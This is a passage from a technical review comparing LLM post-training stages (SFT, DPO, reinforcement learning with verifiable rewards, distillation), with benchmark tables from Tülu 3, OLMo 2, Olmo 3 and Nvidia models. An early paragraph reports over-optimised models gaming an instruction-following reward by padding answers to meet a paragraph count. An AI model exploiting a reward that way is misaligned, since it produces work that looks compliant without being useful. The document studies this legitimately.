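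Tülu 3 also tested two ways of initialising the value model on GSM8K, from the DPO checkpoint and from a reward model trained on general preferences. Starting from the reward model gave the best GSM8K score and higher averages. The final runs used a reward model trained on Tülu 3's own preference data. RLVR does not take its rewards from a reward model, but in this recipe preference data still contributed through the value model, so some of the gain attributed to verifiable rewards may depend on that data.

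Adding the reward model's scores to the checked reward produced lower GSM8K scores and noisier averages than the checked reward alone. The team had also tried online DPO for mathematics, in which the model answers each problem twice and a reward model chooses the better answer. After 200,000 sampled answers, GSM8K scores had improved little or not at all and MATH scores had fallen. Both results suggest that an exact check matters and that practising on the model's own answers is not enough. The online DPO result is weaker evidence because that run also used a different algorithm.

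With a weaker KL penalty, models drifted further and usually ended with lower averages, a pattern the team calls over-optimisation. In the GSM8K trials of the value model, the team lowered β as far as 0.001, and average scores dropped sharply at large divergences. The exception was the trials with reward-model scores, where the run with the largest divergence had the highest average. The team also found over-optimised answers in the IFEval runs that drifted furthest. A program that counts paragraphs gives three paragraphs of padding the same 10 points as three useful ones, so poor writing can earn a high reward on this task.

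### Starting from the SFT model

Lambert and colleagues came closest to leaving out the preference stage when they ran RLVR on GSM8K from both a development DPO checkpoint and the SFT checkpoint it was trained from. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 from each checkpoint, sampling about 100,000 answers per run, or roughly 13 per problem.

RLVR reached the same training reward from the SFT model as from the DPO model, though the SFT model, which was weaker at arithmetic, drifted further from its starting point at the same β. Starting from the DPO model usually gave better scores on the test problems. These scores are the better guide, because after 13 passes over the training problems, a high training reward may partly reflect familiarity with them. They indicate that DPO gave some benefit that RLVR alone did not fully replace.

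In the 8B results, DPO added 8.1 points on GSM8K and RLVR added another 3.3, but RLVR came second, after many of the easier gains had already been made. It would probably have added more if it had come straight after SFT. The trial that skipped DPO covered a single task, so it doesn't show how skipping DPO would affect open-ended answers or general knowledge.

Ai2 later repeated the comparison on a newer 7B model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and a wider range of tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved both starting models and that the DPO model remained better. The difference between them nearly disappeared on some tests, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where reinforcement learning targeted the skill being tested but could add little to the DPO model.

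The two runs in *Olmo 3* used different sets of problems, because the team removed from each run the problems its starting model could already solve. But the SFT model did about equally well with either set, so the choice of problems probably does not explain the DPO model's lead.

### The same stage in OLMo 2

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the Tülu 3 recipe to Ai2's own OLMo 2 base models at four sizes. The replication is not independent, because the same institute ran it with mostly the same data and the same tests, except for the coding tests, which it left out, but it shows how the recipe performs on base models other than Llama 3.1. The table gives the average of ten tests and the scores on the three targeted tests, AlpacaEval 2 and safety.

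| Checkpoint | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B SFT | 36.9 | 52.1 | 13.2 | 50.5 | 2.4 | 93.2 |
| 1B DPO | 40.6 | 59.0 | 14.1 | 67.1 | 9.5 | 89.9 |
| 1B RLVR | 42.7 | 68.3 | 20.7 | 70.1 | 9.1 | 87.6 |
| 7B SFT | 51.4 | 74.6 | 25.3 | 66.9 | 10.2 | 94.6 |
| 7B DPO | 55.9 | 82.6 | 30.3 | 73.0 | 27.9 | 93.7 |
| 7B RLVR | 56.5 | 85.1 | 32.5 | 72.3 | 29.1 | 93.3 |
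| 13B SFT | 56.6 | 76.3 | 29.5 | 68.6 | 11.5 | 94.3 |
| 13B DPO | 62.0 | 82.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 38.3 | 90.3 |
| 13B RLVR | 63.4 | 87.4 | 39.2 | 82.6 | 39.5 | 89.7 |
| 32B SFT | 61.7 | 78.4 | 35.9 | 72.4 | 16.9 | 93.8 |
| 32B DPO | 68.8 | 85.7 | 46.8 | 83.8 | 44.1 | 91.9 |
| 32B RLVR | 68.8 | 87.6 | 49.7 | 85.6 | 42.8 | 85.9 |

RLVR raised GSM8K and MATH scores at all four sizes. Including the Tülu 3 models, MATH scores rose in all seven models, while GSM8K scores rose in six and stayed level in one. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain. Improvement on IFEval is less dependable, since the score fell by 0.7 points at 7B even though the training targeted it.

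The gains were largest at 1B, the only size at which RLVR added more than DPO on both mathematics tests. At the three larger sizes, as at 8B in Tülu 3, DPO improved mathematics more than RLVR did, even though DPO is a general preference stage and RLVR targets mathematics. DPO again had the advantage of being applied first.

After the first RLVR run, the 13B model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model, so the team ran RLVR again on GSM8K alone and then on MATH alone. The 13B gains of 5.1 and 4.0 points therefore come from three runs. The 7B model had a single run, so its gains of 2.5 and 2.2 points are a fairer guide to what one pass of the recipe does.

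Walsh and colleagues used PPO for the 7B and 13B models and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the 1B and 32B models. GRPO has no value model and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The gains therefore don't require PPO or a value model built from preference data, although those choices may affect how large the gains are.

In the last part of pretraining, Walsh and colleagues had also trained the base models on the GSM8K training problems, with solutions, and on millions of similar synthetic problems. The later gain on GSM8K therefore can't be due to new problems from that dataset. Practice with checked answers is a more likely cause, perhaps because it made the models more consistent at a kind of problem they had already learned.

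The next table separates the effect of RLVR on the targeted tests from its effect on the rest. For Tülu 3 405B, only MATH counts as targeted.

| Model | Total change, targeted tests | Total change, other tests | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | +1.3 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | +7.4 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +18.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +4.0 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
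| OLMo 2 13B | +11.5 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +6.6 | −6.3 | 0.0 |

Tülu 3 70B's average was unchanged because its scores hardly moved on any test. OLMo 2 32B improved on all three targeted tests, but its average failure rate on the safety tests rose from 8.1 to 14.1 per cent, which cancelled nearly all of the gain in its overall average. Safety fell after RLVR in six of the seven models, usually by much less, so some loss of refusals looks like a regular side effect of the recipe.

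Results on DeepMind Mathematics, which the team again kept out of development, are less encouraging than those on MATH. At 7B, the score fell from 19.0 after SFT to 17.7 after DPO, then rose to 19.1 after RLVR. At 13B, it fell from 27.1 to 25.4, then rose to 26.8. RLVR therefore did little more than reverse the drop after DPO, whereas MATH scores rose by 7.2 points at 7B and 9.7 at 13B over the same two stages.

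## Comparing stages when the demonstrations are reasoning traces

In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, SFT taught models to write fairly short solutions, and RLVR then added a few points on mathematics. From 2025, developers increasingly fine-tuned models on much longer solutions written by other models. A 7B model trained this way can score above 90 on MATH before any preference or reward stage, which leaves later stages little room to improve its score on that test. They can still add a lot on harder tests, but the gain depends on the starting SFT checkpoint.

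### What the new demonstrations contain

A reasoning trace is the long working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. For the pen prompt ("Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?"), the model might assume £2 per pen and get £24, then reread the prompt, notice that £2 buys three pens, and correct the answer to four lots at £2, or £8. Harder problems need far more working. During reinforcement learning, the answers in *Olmo 3* averaged 14,628 tokens.

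Developers take reasoning traces from models that learned to write them through reinforcement learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to write such traces without demonstrations. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly on its pretrained V3 model, with rewards for a correct final answer and for the requested format. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and its scores rose. It also began to reconsider its earlier steps, often after a word such as "wait".

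R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek addressed this in the full R1 model, which it trained in four stages (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It first ran SFT on a few thousand conversational traces, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of SFT on rejection-sampled answers and material such as writing tasks, and finally more reinforcement learning for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning. R1-Zero is the cleaner evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning. R1's final scores can't be neatly divided between the effects of demonstrations and rewards, because the second round of SFT came after reinforcement learning had already improved the model.

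Other developers then fine-tuned their own models on reasoning traces from R1 and similar models. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, fine-tuned a 7B model on up to 2.2 million of R1's answers to 383,000 mathematics and coding prompts. Ai2 fine-tuned its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on about 2.3 million examples, with traces mainly from R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. After SFT alone, the 7B version scored 94.4 on MATH, while the SFT checkpoints of Tülu 3 had scored 31.5 at 8B and 63.4 at 405B. The demonstrations don't explain the whole difference, since Ai2 had also put reasoning traces into the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining.

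When a student model is fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a model that another developer trained with reinforcement learning, the student's SFT score already includes the benefit of that training. Even if further reinforcement learning adds only two points to the student's score, the other developer's reinforcement learning may have been essential to the reasoning that the student copied.

### Stage results for Olmo 3 Think

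Ai2 published scores for Olmo 3 Think after every stage at 7B and 32B. After SFT, the team ran DPO on pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instructions with constraints and general chat. Programs checked the answers to the first three kinds of prompt, and a language model scored most of the chat answers, so this stage was broader than RLVR in Tülu 3. It also had no KL penalty.

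This table adds several tests. AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, OMEGA is another set of mathematics problems, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. IFBench tests whether models follow types of constraint absent from the training data. HumanEval+ now measures success in a single attempt. The last column gives results for Olmo 3.1 Think, which Ai2 made by continuing the 32B reinforcement learning run.

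| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL | 32B longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
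| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
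| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Reinforcement learning helped most with following checkable instructions. DPO had lowered scores on IFEval and IFBench at both model sizes, and reinforcement learning then raised them by 8.4 to 13.3 points. These two tests account for 54 per cent of the stage's total gain at 7B and 74 per cent at 32B, across the 17 tests that Ai2 reported for these models. Scores on the other 15 rose by an average of about 1.4 points at 7B and 0.5 points at 32B.

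The gain also carried over to unfamiliar constraints, which it hardly did in Tülu 3. Olmo 3 trained on about 30,000 prompts of this kind, twice as many as Tülu 3 did, with up to five constraints in each.

In mathematics, each stage's effect depended on the test. MATH scores were already near their ceiling. At 7B, DPO lowered the score by 2.0 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 2.7, so together they added only 0.7 points to the SFT score. When the team tested the same models repeatedly, MATH scores varied by only about 0.25 points, so these changes are larger than the noise from testing. Scores would probably vary more across repeated training runs.

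DPO raised AIME scores more than the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning did. On average over the two years, the 7B model scored 63.6 after SFT, 68.7 after DPO and 68.1 after reinforcement learning, while the 32B model gained 3.5 points from DPO and 1.3 from reinforcement learning. OMEGA scores rose more from reinforcement learning than from DPO at both sizes, but the reinforcement learning data included 15,000 problems from OMEGA's own training set.

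Code followed the same pattern as AIME. DPO raised LiveCodeBench by 7.3 and 6.1 points, and reinforcement learning added 0.1 and 1.6. HumanEval+ rose with DPO and then slipped slightly. The reward for code also rose more slowly during training than the rewards for the other domains. One might expect the stage that runs programs against tests to help programming most, but in Olmo 3 Think the preference pairs did. (Imitating the preferred answers alone made the SFT model worse, a control that belongs with the question of method against data.)

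Scores on knowledge tests changed much less consistently. Reinforcement learning raised MMLU by 3.0 points at 7B but by only 0.2 at 32B. GPQA fell at 7B and barely changed at 32B, but its scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between repeated evaluations. On PopQA, DPO added 3.9 points at both sizes. Reinforcement learning then lowered the score by 1.0 point at 7B and by 5.1 at 32B, where it fell below the SFT level.

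A rise and fall this quick probably doesn't reflect facts learned and then forgotten. The PopQA score depends on whether the reference answer appears in the response, so a model that names more candidate answers can score higher without knowing more. The teacher may matter more than the reward for larger gains in knowledge. Qwen3 8B scored 85.4 on MMLU against 77.8 for the finished 7B Olmo 3 Think, and Ai2's team attributes the Qwen3 models' lead on knowledge mainly to distillation from Alibaba's largest model.

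The longer 32B run shows how much the stopping point affects the comparison. Ai2 first stopped at 750 steps, then continued to 2,300, when it ran out of compute before performance had levelled off. The extra steps raised the AIME average by another 4.7 points and IFBench by 20.5. DPO accounted for most of the AIME gain in the first release, but by the second, reinforcement learning had added 6.0 points, compared with 3.5 from DPO.

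The same steps erased DPO's entire gain on AlpacaEval. DPO had raised the score from 69.1 to 78.6, but it fell to 74.2 at 750 steps and was back to 69.1 by the end. In earlier trials, the team had found that training on constraints alone raised IFEval but lowered AlpacaEval, and that mixing in judged chat answers prevented the drop. At 32B, mixing them in evidently did not fully prevent it.

Safety scores rose by 14.8 points during the extension, although none of the listed prompt sets was devoted to safety. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, RLVR had usually lowered safety scores. The report doesn't explain the rise, and one long run is too little evidence to treat it as a normal effect of reinforcement learning.

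### The same stages on a model that answers briefly

Ai2 also made Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long trace. Ai2 trained it from the Think SFT checkpoint with a second round of SFT on more than two million mostly short answers, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The 32B model belongs to the later 3.1 release.

| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL |
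|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
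| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Reinforcement learning added 34.6 points on AIME 2025 to the 32B Instruct model, compared with 1.8 points to the 32B Think model in its first RL run. The larger gain reflects Instruct's much lower starting score of 23.3. Instruct still finished at 57.9, below the 66.2 that Think scored after SFT alone.

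Instruct started from that Think SFT checkpoint, so the second round of SFT apparently cut its AIME score from 66.2 to 8.2 by teaching it to answer briefly. Much of the later gain from DPO and reinforcement learning may therefore be recovery of that loss. During reinforcement learning, the 32B model could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer, and Ai2's team notes that MATH and AIME scores rise with answer length. A comparison at equal length would separate the effect of better reasoning from that of longer answers, but the published scores don't include one.

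Some of the earlier training survived the change to short answers. In one trial, a 7B model given SFT on reasoning traces before the short-answer SFT averaged 47.8 on ten tests after both stages, compared with 44.5 after short-answer SFT alone, and it still answered briefly.

Which stage improved code scores most also depended on the model. In the 7B Instruct model, DPO slightly lowered the LiveCodeBench score and reinforcement learning raised it by 10.7 points, while in Think nearly all of the gain came from DPO. Instruct scores on checkable instructions rose by 1.5 to 3.6 points, less than in Think. In all four Olmo 3 models, PopQA scores rose with DPO and then fell with reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval scores followed the same pattern in three of them, with the largest drop, 9.9 points, in the 32B Instruct model.

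Ai2's work on answer length is another reason not to judge a checkpoint only by its current scores. The team limited how much longer the preferred answer in each chat pair could be than the rejected one. This lowered scores on length-sensitive tests after DPO, but the model with shorter answers did better after reinforcement learning. The team suggests that a concise 7B model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per training answer.

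### Why the starting model affects the gain

As in Tülu 3, a model learns almost nothing from a problem that it always or never solves. Most of these projects use GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers to the pen prompt are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones have −0.25. (Nvidia's version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

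Write p for the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt and G for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, then

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99 per cent when p, the chance of solving it on a single attempt, is 0.5. It is 34 per cent when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 8 per cent when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A stronger SFT stage can therefore help RL by enabling the model to solve hard problems some of the time, or leave less to learn by making other problems too easy. Developers adjust the problems to suit the model. For the 7B Think model, Ai2 removed any problem that the starting checkpoint solved in more than 62.5 per cent of attempts.

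*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes the ability to carry out each step of a solution separately from a realistic chance of producing the whole solution. For the pen prompt, a model might correctly divide 12 by 3 and multiply 4 by 2 when asked to, yet never put the steps together. In experiments on artificial tasks with three small language models, Qu found that checkpoints could perform every step reliably and still not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps, the models could produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. Small artificial tasks are very different from AIME problems, but the result fits the arithmetic of mixed groups.

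Pretraining can have a similar effect. When Ai2 ran reinforcement learning directly on two early base models, the one with too little reasoning data in the last part of its pretraining never learned to write longer answers.

In one case, however, a weaker and a stronger starting checkpoint made similar average gains. Ai2 applied reinforcement learning to the 7B Think SFT and DPO checkpoints and compared the results on ten tests. The SFT model's average rose from 70.1 to 71.9, a gain of 1.8 points, and the DPO model's rose from 72.7 to 74.1, a gain of 1.4. DPO therefore added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, which suggests that the model mostly learned different things from the two stages.

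Results were less consistent on individual tests. Reinforcement learning added more to the SFT model than to the DPO model on AIME 2025 (4.8 points versus 1.5), but less on IFEval (4.9 versus 6.4). These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

### Stronger and weaker SFT models in AceReason-Nemotron

Liu and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning recipe and problems to train two SFT models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The weaker model was DeepSeek's distillation of R1, for which *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) had already reported reinforcement learning results, and the stronger was Nvidia's new SFT model. Neither run included a preference stage.

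| Benchmark | Weaker SFT | After RL | Gain | Stronger SFT | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 69.0 | +13.5 | 62.0 | 72.6 | +10.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 | 53.6 | +14.6 | 48.4 | 64.8 | +16.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 | 51.8 | +14.2 | 48.8 | 57.2 | +8.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 | 44.1 | +10.0 | 43.8 | 52.1 | +8.3 |

The stronger SFT model finished ahead on all four tests but gained less than the weaker one on three of them. The exception was AIME 2025, where its lead grew from 9.4 to 11.2 points. It had little left to gain on easier tests, rising by 1.2 points on a 500-problem subset of MATH and by 1.4 on EvalPlus, a set of short programming tasks.

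In a separate experiment using only mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two versions of their own SFT model, trained on different amounts of data. On AIME 2024, the version trained on less data started 6.6 points behind the other and finished 1.6 points behind, so reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. DeepSeek's distilled model started level with the weaker version and finished at about the same score.

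Two pipelines can evidently reach similar ability through gains at different stages. The finished Nvidia model scored 72.6 and 64.8 on the two AIME exams, and Ai2's 7B Olmo 3 Think scored 71.6 and 64.6 under similar test settings. Reinforcement learning added 10.6 and 16.4 points to the Nvidia model's scores. Olmo had already reached 74.6 and 62.7 by the end of DPO, and reinforcement learning then lowered the first score by 3.0 points and raised the second by 1.9.

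Nvidia's SFT baseline was strong but could probably have been stronger. When Nvidia last enlarged the SFT data, nearly doubling the number of answers per prompt, the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3 to 49.3, about half as much as it later rose with reinforcement learning. OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, another Nvidia model, was trained with SFT alone and scored 74.8 on AIME 2024, above the finished AceReason model, though it scored 61.2 on AIME 2025. More or better traces might therefore have produced part of the gain that came from reinforcement learning.

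Settings within the reinforcement learning stage also made a large difference. In one part of the mathematics training, Liu and colleagues sampled training answers at three temperatures, starting from the same model each time. Scores on AIME 2024 rose by 2.6 points at a temperature of 0.6, by 5.6 at 0.85 and by 3.3 at 1.0. The model explored too little at 0.6, and more of its early answers were wrong at 1.0. A small gain from reinforcement learning may therefore mean that the developers chose the wrong temperature for that SFT model.

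The Nvidia run also shows why comparing successive checkpoints can undervalue a part of the training. In the first part, which limited answers to 8,000 tokens, scores fell and then returned to about where they had started. But when the researchers skipped this part, the later parts gave worse results. They suspect that the model was learning to write more compactly, which helped once they allowed longer answers.

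Training on mathematics also improved coding scores. After all the mathematics-only parts of training, and before any training on code, LiveCodeBench v5 had risen from 48.8 to 53.5 and v6 from 43.8 to 48.0. These increases are about half of the finished model's gains on those tests. According to *AceReason-Nemotron*, training on code also led to a higher final LiveCodeBench score when it started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics.

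### When a higher SFT score misleads

Liu and colleagues concluded that a stronger SFT model gives a better final model, as long as the reinforcement learning is effective. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this much more widely and found many exceptions. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours, and measured each on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO. In a set of runs from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a linear fit from SFT scores explained only 43 per cent of the variation in final scores.

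Repeated training of the 12B Mistral NeMo model on the same demonstrations, Nvidia's AceReason SFT data, raised its SFT scores for up to four passes, but its scores after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. For Qwen3 4B, SFT raised scores well above the base model's, yet the more SFT the model had, the worse it did after reinforcement learning. Some SFT models ended up scoring lower than a base model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

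Choosing easy demonstrations had a similar effect. When Kang and colleagues trained on only the shortest traces, SFT scores rose faster than with a random selection, but final scores were significantly lower. Short traces resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly but may learn little that helps with harder problems.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The SFT models that Liu's team compared differed mainly in how much data they had seen, and Kang and colleagues also found that more examples raised both SFT and final scores for Mistral NeMo. The misleading SFT gains came mostly from repeating or simplifying the data. Nvidia trained for five or six passes without apparent harm, but its dataset was far larger and its reinforcement learning much longer. It also didn't publish a run that started from fewer passes. Qwen3 4B is still an exception,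 because more SFT examples raised its SFT score but left its final score flat.

Other measurements predicted the outcome better than SFT accuracy did. One was the model's loss on held-out traces. Repeated passes eventually raised this loss, a sign that the model was memorising its training data, and models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts also helped predict the outcome. Together, these measures explained a larger proportion of the variation than SFT accuracy did, by as much as 0.5.

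Two checkpoints with the same score can also respond very differently. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher judges every token of it. Write y for the student's answer, |y| for its length, and pₜ and qₜ for the student's and teacher's probabilities over the next token at position t. The loss is

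on-policy distillation loss = average over the student's answers of (1 / |y|) · Σₜ KL( pₜ ‖ qₜ )

If the student starts the pen problem with "Twelve pens at £2 each", a good teacher gives "each" a low probability, and on-policy distillation makes the student less likely to write it. In SFT, the student would see only the teacher's solution, so its own mistake would not be corrected. Acikgoz and colleagues cite MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, both from 2026, as pipelines that put on-policy distillation before RLVR, so stage comparisons now often have to account for this added stage.

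The researchers trained some Qwen3 4B base models with SFT and others with distillation, using the same 14B teacher, then ran the same RLVR on all of them. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests and one science test. The SFT models were slightly more accurate when RLVR began, but after 260 steps they scored between 33.4 and 36.8 per cent, while the distilled models scored between 38.5 and 43.1. The SFT models had stalled by about step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving.

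The SFT and distilled models overlapped in entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's token probabilities are. Some SFT models started with more entropy than distilled ones and still scored lower after RLVR. This evidence doesn't support the simple form of a common explanation, that SFT leaves a model with too little variety in its answers for reinforcement learning to work with. The distilled models may have benefited from practising on their own answers, as they would again in RLVR. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the ranges come from different checkpoints rather than repeated runs and the preparation differed in a few other details.

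In the same experiments, a later stage undid an earlier gain. A student that had reached 38.5 per cent through RLVR fell to 28.4 when the researchers distilled the 14B teacher into it, even though the teacher scored 42.1. The student kept becoming more like the teacher as its score fell. A student given a short SFT stage instead of RLVR reached 35.4 per cent under the same distillation and did not later decline.

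The teacher also affects whether distillation or reinforcement learning does more for a small model. With the original teacher, distillation alone raised the 4B student from 18.9 to at most 33.6 per cent, less than RLVR had achieved. Acikgoz and colleagues then used RLVR to raise the teacher to about 57 per cent, and distillation from this improved teacher raised the student to as high as 43.7 per cent. When they instead fine-tuned the teacher on its own correct answers to the same prompts, neither the teacher nor the student improved much.

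## Separating the training method from the data it brings

A reinforcement learning stage after SFT usually changes the data as well as the training method, though reinforcement learning tends to get the credit for any improvement. The stage adds prompts that were not in the SFT run, additional labels from people or a judge model, and the information about good answers that those labels carry. InstructGPT's later stage, for example, used better-matched prompts and about twelve times as much compute as SFT. A better final checkpoint shows that the combined changes helped. To find out whether the method mattered, researchers have to compare different methods on the same data.

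Suppose a labeler prefers "Twelve pens cost £8" to "Twelve pens cost £24" as an answer to the pen prompt. A developer using PPO would train a reward model on that choice, but could instead fine-tune the language model on the preferred answer. If fine-tuning works equally well, the labeler's choice was valuable and PPO was not needed. The table lists this control and three others.

| Control | What stays the same | What a remaining gap suggests |
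|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred answers | Prompts, preferred answers, the judge's choices | The rejected answers matter, or the way a method uses them |
| SFT on the best of n samples | Prompts, reward model | Selecting good answers does not account for the whole gain |
| DPO and PPO on the same pairs | Prompts, both answers, labels | A separate reward model or newly sampled answers matter |
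| Equal labelling budgets | Labelers' time | Comparisons are a better use of that time than demonstrations |

### Imitating the preferred answers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran most of these controls in one experiment. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, sampled two answers from the resulting model for each of another 10,000 instructions, and paid crowdworkers to choose between them. They then tried several methods on the same comparisons. They repeated the experiment with simulated labelers, language models prompted to judge answers, and randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

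The scores are win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 instructions, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. In the human column, people supplied both the training labels and the final judgements.

| Method | Simulated labelers | Human labelers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations (starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
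| Further SFT on best-of-n samples | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-1024, with no further training | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 46.8 | – |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |

DPO and SFT on the preferred answers are the cleanest comparison because both used the same instructions, answers and simulated choices. DPO raised the win rate by 10 points. SFT on the preferred answers left it unchanged, and lowered it by 6 points when humans made the choices.

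Dubois and colleagues suggested that a separate reward model may be important, because methods other than DPO that learned directly from pairs did badly. Their DPO result counts against this, since DPO tied with PPO in simulation using neither a separate reward model nor the 20,000 extra unlabelled instructions that the team had set aside for methods such as PPO.

Imitation may have failed here because the preferred answers were not very good. The SFT model itself generated them, at a higher sampling temperature than the team used for testing. If sample quality is normally distributed, the better of two samples averages only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and flipping a quarter of the labels halves that advantage. The best of 16 would average 1.77 standard deviations above.

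SFT on best-of-n samples is a fairer test of imitation, and it is close to the strict baseline that Li and Liu ask for. It improved results by 5.2 points in simulation but by only 1.4 points with human labels, which is within the noise. PPO scored 4.9 points higher than this baseline in simulation and 9.4 points higher with human labels. So selecting good answers and imitating them did not account for all of PPO's gain, at least with a single round of selection.

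The quality of the labels mattered about as much as the choice of method. When people judged the results, PPO trained on human choices won 55 per cent of comparisons. PPO trained on choices from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50 per cent, and PPO trained on the deliberately noisy simulated choices won 43 per cent, slightly less than the SFT model it started from.

Length may also explain part of the gain. PPO more than doubled the average length of the answers, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated labelers tended to prefer longer ones. When the researchers told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, people slightly preferred the 7B PPO model's answers to ChatGPT's. In a similar automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89 per cent of its comparisons against Davinci003, while the PPO model won 44 per cent.

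Length and taste are less of a concern in *Olmo 3*, where most of the tests have checkable answers. Ai2's team started with a development version of the 7B SFT model, which averaged 70.3 on ten tests, and tried two ways of training it further. SFT on only the preferred traces, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5, with losses on all ten tests. DPO on the full pairs, with rejected traces from Qwen3 0.6B, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9, with gains on seven tests.

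| Benchmark | SFT start | Further SFT on preferred traces | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
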